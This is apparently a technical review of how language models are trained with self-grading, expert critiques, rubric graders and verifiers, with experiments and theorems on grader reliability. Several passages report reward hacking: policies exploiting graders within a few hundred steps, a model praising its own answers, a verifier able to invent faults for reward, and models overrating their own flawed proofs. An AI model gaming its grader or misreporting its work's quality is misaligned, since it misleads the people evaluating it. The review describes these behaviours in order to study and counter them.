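Most of the expert samples in the rubric runs went into checking the rubrics. Comparing the candidate rubrics took 800 samples, because the correlation is hard to measure with fewer. If the first set of rubrics lasts for 350 steps, as it did in one of the paper's comparisons, seven checks of 100 stories each add another 700. The total is about 1,500 expert samples, and fewer than 1% of them went into writing the rubrics. Later rounds could reuse some of the earlier samples.

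Ye and Benton tried choosing the ten samples on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method produced better rubrics than random choice. Careful selection did help in competition mathematics, where CARE used each true answer to correct the reward on that problem. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the critiques only influenced general instructions, and two rubrics based on the same ten samples often differed more than rubrics based on different selection methods.

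### Training the grader on critiques

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better than giving it new instructions. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's critique, reasoning about the score, and score. Every few hundred steps, the expert critiqued the policy's latest answers, and the grader trained on those critiques as well.

This method needs a large first batch of critiques. Training Qwen3-8B on a small number of them made its grades agree less with the expert's, and agreement rose above its original level only after more examples and several passes through them. Even the smallest schedule therefore began with 3,000 critiques. With the smaller schedules, training also became unstable in later rounds. Ye and Benton give this instability as the main reason the story writer stopped at about 80%.

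The grader also needed to learn from stories the policy wrote later in training. Ye and Benton used graders from different rounds to each train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The first-round grader, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not recover the full gap, but the second- and third-round graders did. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories, so testing them on those stories would not have shown which were better. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps of training.

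### Why written feedback beat bare scores

In another run, Ye and Benton discarded the critiques and trained the grader to predict only the expert's score. The grader received as many expert samples as in the largest schedule, but the policy exploited it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but only briefly.

A critique names a story's faults, so the grader can learn to detect them in new stories. A score of 62 does not show whether the story lost marks for a confused ending or for clichés. A grader given only scores may learn a shortcut, such as rewarding a style that good stories happened to share. The policy can then copy that style without writing a better story.

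Ye and Benton also tried the reverse, leaving out the expert's scores. They showed Qwen3-8B the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own assessment. They removed any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the grader to write the remaining ones without seeing the critique. With as many expert samples as in the smallest schedule, this again recovered about 80% of the gap. Experts who can explain what is wrong with a story may therefore not need to score it.

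The comparison is flawed because the score-only grader gave its number directly, while the other graders wrote out an assessment first. Part of the difference may come from this reasoning rather than the expert's critiques. Testing a grader that reasons in writing but learns only from scores would separate the two explanations. In the medical experiments, GPT-4.1's verdicts alone did improve the graders, although those graders had rubrics to apply.

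### Did the stronger model need less help?

Haiku recovered nearly five times as much of the gap as Qwen3-8B when each model used its own grades. Haiku needed about 10,000 expert samples to recover the whole gap, while Qwen3-8B needed 50,000. Both results are consistent with stronger models needing less outside grading. Ye and Benton suggest that more intelligent models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

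However, several other things changed along with the model:

- **The task.** A grader may find it easier to spot a missing control group in a research plan than a weak ending in a story.
- **The size of the gap.** Full expert grading added 39 points for stories but only 18 for plans, so each point counts for more than twice as much in Haiku's percentage. Measured in points, Haiku's gain from its own grades was a little over twice Qwen's, not five times.
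- **The expert.** Haiku and its expert are both Anthropic models and may have similar preferences, whereas Qwen3-8B comes from Alibaba.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and the policy began to exploit the grader at different times in different runs. To isolate the effect of capability, they would have to train both models on both tasks with the same expert.

Even if the effect is real, Haiku's own judgement was far from sufficient. It left 61% of the gap open, and fine-tuning on critiques closed it.

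### One teacher answer per question

Giving a model a good answer to refer to when it grades its own answers takes less outside work than grading them all for it. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this for organisations that run small models on their own computers. A stronger teacher model answers each question once. The small model then writes several answers and scores them with the teacher's answer in view. For 1,000 questions with eight answers each, the teacher writes 1,000 answers instead of grading 8,000.

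The small model first learns to imitate the teacher's answers. In the second stage, it gives each of its own answers a score $s_k$. It also scores the teacher's answer against itself, which gives a reference score $s^*$. The difference $r_k = s_k - s^*$ shows how far an answer falls short of the teacher's. The method turns the differences into target shares:

$$D_k \propto \sigma(\gamma r_k)\,e^{r_k/\tau}$$

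Here $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ control how strongly the shares favour the best answers. Training then adjusts the policy so that its relative probabilities for the answers match these shares.

Suppose the teacher's answer scores 1 and three of the small model's answers score 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3. With $\tau = 1.2$, the value Kou and colleagues chose, and an assumed $\gamma$ of 5, the shares are about 81%, 16% and 3%.

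The experiments tested this on two kinds of creative writing and two kinds of competition mathematics. A much larger Qwen model compared the answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows length-corrected win rates averaged over the four tasks, calculated from the paper's results.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher only | 50.2% | 42.6% |
| Then own scores, without the teacher's answer | 50.6% | 52.2% |
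| Then own scores with the teacher's answer, GRPO | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| Then own scores with the teacher's answer, target shares | 59.5% | 57.9% |

The full method did best with both models, but the teacher's answer alone was not enough. With ordinary GRPO, Llama did worse when the teacher's answer was in view than when it wasn't, though the run without the answer also used a different training algorithm. The problem may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies small and possibly random differences. It treats scores of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 exactly like scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, whereas the target shares would be almost equal in the first case.

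Kou and colleagues prove that the target shares keep the answers in the order of the model's own scores, but not that this order is correct. They also prove that the average score under the target shares is at most $\tau \ln K$ below the best score, where $K$ is the number of answers. With $\tau = 1.2$ and three answers, this limit is 1.3. Judging by the paper's examples, scores appear to range from 0 to 1, so the limit guarantees nothing because the gap could not exceed 1 anyway.

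These results do not suggest that the stronger model needed the teacher less. Qwen2.5-7B had the higher win rate after the first stage, but it gained almost nothing from its own unaided scores. The full method did 8.8 points better than unaided scoring for Qwen and 5.8 points better for Llama. The win rates against GPT-4o may be biased, because the published judging prompt always puts the small model's answer first.

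The method did worse on questions about pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen that accepts images, won 13.6% of comparisons on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and 23.1% after the second. Kou and colleagues warn that a weak model may grade poorly even when it has a good answer to compare against.

### Capable models that judge research poorly

Ye and Benton's second experiment assumes that Claude Opus 4.5 can stand in for an expert on research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research by the standards of human researchers. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to generate, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher, with strong confidence, scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point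 scale.

The task is to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Release date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | – | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
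| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |

Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general agentic tasks, did not do noticeably better than guessing. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60% but did not consistently help the other models.

Two of the models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, were the policy and the expert in the research-plan experiment. Haiku 4.5 scored 56% and Opus 4.5 scored 54%, so there is no sign here that the expert judged research better than the model it was teaching. The tasks differ, though, and Opus 4.5 could reason for longer when it graded plans. Ye and Benton's result on saving expert samples also requires only that the expert grade consistently, not that it grade well. But the 18-point gain shows that Haiku learned to write plans that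 Opus 4.5 prefers, and human researchers might not find those plans better.

Real experts would also be slower and less consistent. The researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. At that speed, grading 10,000 research plans would take about 1,700 hours. Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs of proposals written for the same question, hardly better than chance. Discussion and filtering for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. A grader trained on quick individual judgements might therefore learn much less than one trained on Opus 4.5's critiques.

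The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Baig and colleagues generated the proposals from research questions and told the researchers grading them not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models got the same instruction but often judged by this anyway, and they did worse on pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, but judging them resembles what a self-grading model has to do, because GRPO always compares answers to the same question. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs from different questions, with 69% accuracy.

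The benchmark is limited because one researcher supplied 38 of its 92 preferences, and because it measures agreement with researchers, which is different from predicting which project would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that ten minutes per proposal gave people too little time, and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

Newer models were not reliably better judges. Haiku 4.5, the oldest model Baig and colleagues tested, scored slightly higher than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out about nine months later. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 41% reflects a consistent bias rather than chance, training on its grades would push a policy away from what researchers prefer.

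Other research skills have improved quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half as much computing, and the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A model in *TasteVal* sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it can correct a bad idea. A model judging proposals in *TASTE* gets no such feedback, and neither does a model grading its own research plans.

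## Large production models that grade themselves

Companies also use self-grading to train models they release, including some of the largest models with published training methods. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have described their methods. Both combined self-grading with external grading but rarely reported how much external grading they used. Developers seldom repeat training at this scale to measure the effect of one component.

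### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each word or word fragment. The Flash version has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. (Moonshot has since released a larger open model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), with 2.8 trillion parameters.)

DeepSeek uses fixed rules or software tests to grade tasks whose results are easy to check. For tasks that are hard to check, developers usually collect many human preferences and train a *scalar reward model*, a separate network that reads an answer and outputs one number. DeepSeek used no such network for V4 and had the policy itself judge answers to tasks that come with rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its answering.

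According to DeepSeek, this makes the scoring "highly robust" and gives better results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". In its account of this stage of training, DeepSeek gives no measurements to support either claim. It does not say how many annotations it used, compare the results with those from a scalar reward model, or explain who wrote the rubrics or how it rewarded the judging. The rubrics could be the larger source of outside help, as they were in the medical experiments of Ye and colleagues.

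Lu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Moore Threads have published a method, Unified Reward & Policy Optimization (URPO), that trains one model to both answer and judge in a single GRPO run. The training data mixes open-ended instructions, checkable problems, and pairs of answers for which the better one is known. The model learns to judge from the pairs and uses that skill to reward its own answers to the open-ended instructions. DeepSeek may use its human annotations in a similar way.

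The released V4 models learned from self-grading only indirectly. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and self-grading took place at this stage. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten specialists. That model wrote answers, and DeepSeek moved its probabilities for each next word towards those of the relevant specialist, without grading the answers.

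This makes it hard to attribute the final model's strengths to self-grading. In DeepSeek's own comparison on everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4-Pro won 62.7% of comparisons and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 34.1%. V4-Pro also won 77.5% of comparisons on the quality of creative writing, though Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the hardest prompts. A model trained with self-grading can evidently write well, but a scalar reward model might have produced the same results.

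### Voting in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek had already used some self-grading in an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two graders for open-ended questions. One was a separate reward model, which DeepSeek trained from a fine-tuned version of V3 on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. The other was V3 itself, which judged answers several times against written principles, as in constitutional AI, and its votes served as feedback.

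In this case DeepSeek did measure the grader, using RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers.

| Judge | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 86.7 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 88.7 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one judgement | 87.0 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, six votes | 89.6 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 |

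With six votes, V3 judged slightly better on average than the best outside models in the comparison. This suggests that the strongest models might need less help from a teacher simply because no clearly better teacher exists. That wouldn't mean their own judgement is good enough.

Voting also had a small effect. If V3's mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every question, six votes would have raised its accuracy from 87% to about 98%. Accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, so V3 must have made most of its mistakes consistently, and voting cannot remove consistent mistakes.

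DeepSeek states that the self-feedback significantly improved V3 in subjective evaluations, but reports no comparison of the model with and without it. V3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 70.0%, compared with 50.5% for its predecessor, V2.5. The two models differ in so many ways that this gap is weak evidence about the effect of self-grading.

The change from V3 to V4 fits the idea that capability matters more than size in determining whether a model can replace a separate reward model. DeepSeek describes the new method for both V4 models, and the smaller one, Flash, is less than half the size of V3. Yet even before this stage of training, Flash beat the equally early version of V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter successor to V3, on most benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek changed the grading method at the same time as the model.

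### How small a "minimal set" could be

The amount of external grading is known for a much smaller experiment. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two graders that apply rubrics to answers. One is Qwen3-8B, which writes out its judgements. The other is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model, here Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers trained the probe on 500 answers, using GPT-4o's labels for whether 3,766 criteria were met. The labels cost about $2.43.

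The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on science questions, and the one trained with Qwen3-8B scored 0.594. Judging with the probe also took less than a tenth of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and scored the final test, so part of the probe's advantage may come from having learned GPT-4o's particular preferences.

Neither grader was the policy, and both models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V4, but the result still makes DeepSeek's statement more plausible. When rubrics already exist, a few thousand yes-or-no verdicts can turn a weak model into a useful grader. A strong model may need fewer, or none, as with the 32B model in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

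### Kimi K2 and the use of checkable tasks

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, in July 2025. On its website, Kimi contrasts competition mathematics and programming, whose results can be verified, with writing a research report, whose result usually cannot. For tasks like the report, K2 acts as its own critic:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
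2. K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. As the critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs, using rubrics, and ranks them.
4. Training reinforces the answers that rank higher.
5. Meanwhile, K2 also attempts tasks with checkable results, and Moonshot uses those results to keep updating the critic.

The rubrics fall into three groups. A core set describes the general behavior Moonshot wants from K2, which is to be clear and relevant, fluent in conversation, and objective in tone. A few strict rules guard against reward hacking. K2 must not open with a compliment to the user. It also must not explain why its own answer is good, which Rentschler and Roberts's arithmetic model had learned to do. Moonshot's staff wrote the third group for particular kinds of instruction.

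The fifth step sets K2 apart from most of the self-graders described so far because it uses external grading in one domain to support K2's own judgement in another. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to an equation, and only one matches the answer key. If the critic prefers the other, checking its choice against the key reveals the mistake, and training can correct it. The same critic then compares essays, which have no answer key.

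Because the critic learns from K2's latest answers, it has a chance to keep up as the policy changes. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, from researchers at Meta, supports this part of the design. They got better results when their language model grader practised on answers from the policy it would later grade. Ye and Benton likewise found that their story grader had to learn from stories written later in training.

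It is less clear that skill at judging mathematics carries over to essays. Training on equations might teach a critic to read closely and notice contradictions, but an answer key contains no information about why an essay is dull. Moonshot's description of the method does not report how well the critic judged essays before and after the updates, or include a run without them. The nearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that true answers in mathematics helped a model learn from its votes in other subjects, though those subjects also had questions with definite answers.

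Moonshot also doesn't report how much preference data or how many human-written rubrics it used. K2 had other graders besides itself, including a separately trained model that looks for factual claims unsupported by the text K2 was given.

The finished K2 did well with human judges. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on LMSYS Arena, a public site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking was based on more than 3,000 votes. In Moonshot's own comparisons on open-ended Chinese tasks, K2 beat ChatGPT-4o 65.4% of the time and lost 17.0%. As with DeepSeek-V4, these results reflect all of K2's training.

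Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make K2 sound certain about open questions, because they discourage disclaimers and hedging and reward direct, decisive answers. As with Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, a more accurate critic would not solve this problem.

### Teaching a model to grade proofs

Self-grading is easiest when an answer can be checked in a few simple steps, as in the number puzzle Countdown. A mathematical proof is much harder to check because it may have no final answer to compare with a key, and a single false step can invalidate several pages. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and grade them. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often approved proofs with obvious flaws.

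Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. They do not report how many proofs the experts scored.

With these scores they trained a grader, which they call the *verifier*. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier earns

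$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it uses the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

Under this reward, the verifier can earn full marks on a wrong proof by giving it 0 and inventing a fault, without finding the real one. To prevent this, the researchers also had experts grade a sample of the verifier's written criticisms, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the faults in a criticism exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so that the verifier was no longer rewarded for inventing faults.

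The meta-verifier's average mark for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same, though Shao and colleagues do not give the accuracy figure. The marks do not measure agreement with people, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ones. Lan and colleagues' medical models show how far such marks can rise above those of an outside judge.

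### Rewarding the model for admitting mistakes

The proof writer started as a copy of the verifier and was trained on the verifier's scores. The method is therefore a form of self-rewarding training, but with a grader that had first learned from experts.

Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tends to declare it correct, even when the separate verifier easily finds faults. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment as well. The policy writes a proof and then its own criticism and score. If both have the right format, the reward is

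$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the mark for its criticism. The table shows the highest reward possible in several cases.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
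| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a given proof, the policy gets the highest reward when its assessment of the proof's quality matches the verifier's. It gets a higher reward still if it finds and fixes the faults before it finishes. But the reward for honesty depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier misses a fault, the policy gets full marks for a wrong proof and for calling it correct.

### Replacing the experts

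As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Scoring them by hand took longer and longer. The researchers first had the verifier produce several criticisms of each proof, so that the experts could start from a list of possible faults. Checking a reported fault turned out to be easier than finding one, and they used this to automate the scoring:

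1. The verifier criticises each proof many times.
2. When a criticism reports a fault, the model checks that criticism several times, and the criticism stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed criticisms give the proof the lowest score that it received, that score becomes its label.
4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the label is 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to the experts.

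If a single criticism finds a certain subtle fault 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 independent criticisms finds it is 97%. A simple majority vote would usually miss the fault, because most of the criticisms do. But if each criticism wrongly reports a fault in a correct proof 10% of the time, at least one of the 16 will raise a false alarm in 81% of cases, so the checks in the second step are essential. The procedure still cannot catch a fault that the verifier never notices.

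In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced the experts' scores. Among the large models with published methods, this is the clearest case of a model that needed outside grading at first and later did without it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they give no rate of agreement. They also report no run that stopped using experts earlier or began with fewer expert scores, so how much human scoring the method needs is unknown.

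### How well the proofs stood up

Shao and colleagues used their own verifier to score some of the tests. It gave higher scores to DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs than to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition. This comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained to score well with the same verifier or an earlier version of it.

Human experts graded the more important tests. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

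These results required a great deal of self-grading while the model worked on each problem. It began with 64 proofs and criticised each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 criticisms. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64. On the other problems, the model could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs.

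The model's judgement therefore largely matched the experts' on the 24 problems in these three contests. This agreement is stronger evidence than the verifier's marks during training, because the experts' grades were not part of the reward. It does not show how reliable a single criticism is, and the training rewards did not use such an extensive search.

DeepSeek later combined this kind of self-checking with a check that needs no judgement. In one test of DeepSeek-V4, the model wrote proofs in ordinary language, discarded those that failed its own checks, and used the rest as guides for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A proof counted only if the computer accepted it. The system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam.

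## What proofs and measurements say about replacing external labels

The experiments described so far each cover a few models and tasks. Two mathematical results make more general claims. According to the first, which is about how confident a model is in its answers, a model that trains on its own scores reaches a stable state without any labels, even from a poor start. The second is about measuring how many answers are right, so it can be true alongside the first. It shows that a judge that is no more accurate than the model it judges can replace at most half of the true labels.

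### A proof about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, by Shi Fu and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University, analyses a very simple self-reward. In round $t$, the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives the response. The model writes no judgement. In each round it produces $n$ pairs of responses, and a variant of DPO trains it to favour the more probable one in each pair. A constant $\beta$ sets how cautious the update is. If training fits this objective perfectly, each response's new probability is proportional to

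$$\pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the update squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If three responses have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, one round changes these to 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. After four rounds, the first response has a probability of 0.89 and the third has a probability close to 0. As with majority voting, the most probable response gains whether or not it is correct.

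Real training sees only $n$ pairs, so it may miss a favourite that rarely comes up. The paper measures this difficulty with the *policy condition number*

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most probable response to $x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. If the favourite has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, $\kappa_t$ is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. Because a response is a whole text, $\kappa_t$ can be enormous. If each of the 200 words in a favourite response has a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 28,500.

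The first theorem concerns a single update. For any training method of this kind, there is a hard case in which the new model gives its own favourite a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_0$ describes the starting model and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. Taking $\log|\Pi|$ as 1 and ignoring smaller factors, a starting model with $\kappa_0 = 100$ and 10,000 pairs would fail on 10% of prompts in the hard case, and one with $\kappa_0 = 2{,}500$ on 50%. This is a worst case, so a weak starting model does not always fail.

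The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. With a probability of at least $1 - \rho$, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{U + V}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad U = c^{-1/2}, \qquad V = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + \sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\delta$ is how far from certainty the model may remain, and $\rho$ is the chance that unlucky samples break the guarantee. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that the ideal updated model is one that training can produce.

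Suppose $n$ = 10,000, $c$ = 0.04, $\kappa_0$ = 16, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound develops as follows:

| Rounds | First term, $U$ | Second term, $V$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.00 | 36% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.19 | 21% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.04 | 20% |

The second term, which contains the starting model's condition number, shrinks exponentially. The rest falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many pairs would halve it to 10%. Fu and colleagues point out that this pattern matches experiments in which most of the improvement comes in the early rounds.

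But the exponential decay matters less than it appears to. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence in any round, including round 0, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, which is 25 in the example. The second term is never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A weak starting model also makes $c$ small, which permanently raises the first term. By the paper's own definitions, the final error therefore still depends partly on the starting model, although the paper says it does not.

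Fu and colleagues prove a more specific version for linear softmax models, which are much simpler than real language models. They leave full language models as an open problem. For a linear model with $d$ features, the bound grows roughly with $d^{3/2}$. With 4,000 features, that factor alone makes the bound meaningless unless $n$ exceeds 60 billion. They remove most of the dependence on $d$ by assuming that a few directions account for nearly all the variation in the features.

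Most importantly, the theorem guarantees agreement with the model's own scores, not correctness. According to the paper, the early rounds do not aim at "fitting an external true preference". A model that answers 0 to every problem with complete certainty satisfies the guarantee, so the collapsed mathematics models would count as successes.

Accuracy can still rise, as in the majority-vote theorem, if the model's favourite responses are right more often than its random attempts.

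### Why a judge can save at most half the labels

Measuring how often a model answers correctly requires true labels, but a judge model might reduce how many are needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate by how much. In their setup, a developer wants to estimate the unknown probability $b$ that a model answers correctly, using a few expensive true labels and many cheap verdicts from the judge.

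A judge model's verdicts may be biased, but true labels can correct for this. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 100,000 unlabelled answers. On another 1,000 answers with true labels, it approves 81%, but 75% are right. The judge overrates the model by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 74%. This method, *prediction-powered inference*, gives the right result on average. But the correction's precision depends on the 1,000 labelled answers, so a million more verdicts on unlabelled answers would not improve it.

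With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting of the two sources, $n$ labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

labels without a judge, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if the labelled answers are a random sample and the verdicts are yes or no. They then prove that $r^2$ is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. The judge can then at most double the value of the labels.

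The limit follows from counting errors. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least as many mistakes as the model does. The judge's mistakes are the wrong answers it approves and the right answers it rejects. The model's mistakes are the wrong answers the judge approves and the wrong answers it rejects. Since the approved wrong answers appear in both totals, the judge must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones. A rejected answer is therefore wrong at most half the time. The squared correlation can be written as

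$$r^2 = \big[P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})\big] \times \big[P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{right})\big]$$

If a judge does better than chance, the first bracket is at most 1/2 and the second is at most 1, so $r^2$ is at most 1/2.

When a model is right 80% of the time and a judge agrees with the truth 80% of the time, the value of 1,000 labels depends on which mistakes the judge makes. If it misjudges a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, $r^2$ is 0.26 and the labels are worth about 1,360 labels without a judge. The best possible judge with this agreement rate would reject every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones. The labels would then be worth 1,600, and the standard error of the estimate would fall from 1.26 percentage points with the labels alone to 1.00. Their value approaches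 2,000 only when the model is almost always right.

A better judge can save more. The limit rises to 4,000 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20,000 if it makes a tenth as many.

A judge can often agree with the truth without being useful. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves a random 90% of its answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right.

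Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value of the labels more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It less than doubled even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

### Measuring a model and training one

The theorem concerns an unbiased estimate of one average, so it sets no minimum for the labels that training needs. Training only needs grades that push the policy in the right direction. Under Rad and colleagues' threshold, even a badly biased grader can provide these if it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. The theorem is therefore consistent with the experiments in which labels for 10%, or even 1%, of the problems were nearly enough.

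The limit does apply to finding out whether training worked. Suppose a developer wants to know whether self-rewarding raised a model's accuracy from 80% to 82%, and tests the versions from before and after training on separate random samples. The developer needs about 3,000 labels per version for the difference to be twice its standard error. A judge no more accurate than either version could reduce this to about 1,500 at best. Testing both versions on the same questions would take fewer labels, but a developer who trains a model without labels still needs some to show that it has improved.

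The paper also shows that once a policy is better than the model that supplies its pseudo-labels, further improvement can lower its reward. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of them are right. A model that gets the same 80 right and 5 more disagrees with the key on 5 questions and scores 95. A better model that gets the 80 right and 10 more disagrees on 10 and scores 90.

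These limits assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Where checking is much easier, as in the number puzzle Countdown, a judge can save far more labels.

### How the benefit of self-checking changes with scale

Song and colleagues measured in 2024 how much models benefit from checking their own answers. They used models trained only to continue text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each one, and the researchers kept those that passed. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the answers kept minus the accuracy of all the answers. The *relative gap* divides this, question by question, by the distance to perfect accuracy:

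$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy of answers kept} - \text{accuracy of all answers}}{1 - \text{accuracy of all answers}}$$

If checking raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 66%, the gap is 6 points and the relative gap is 15%. If it raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, the gap is 3 points, but the relative gap is 30%.

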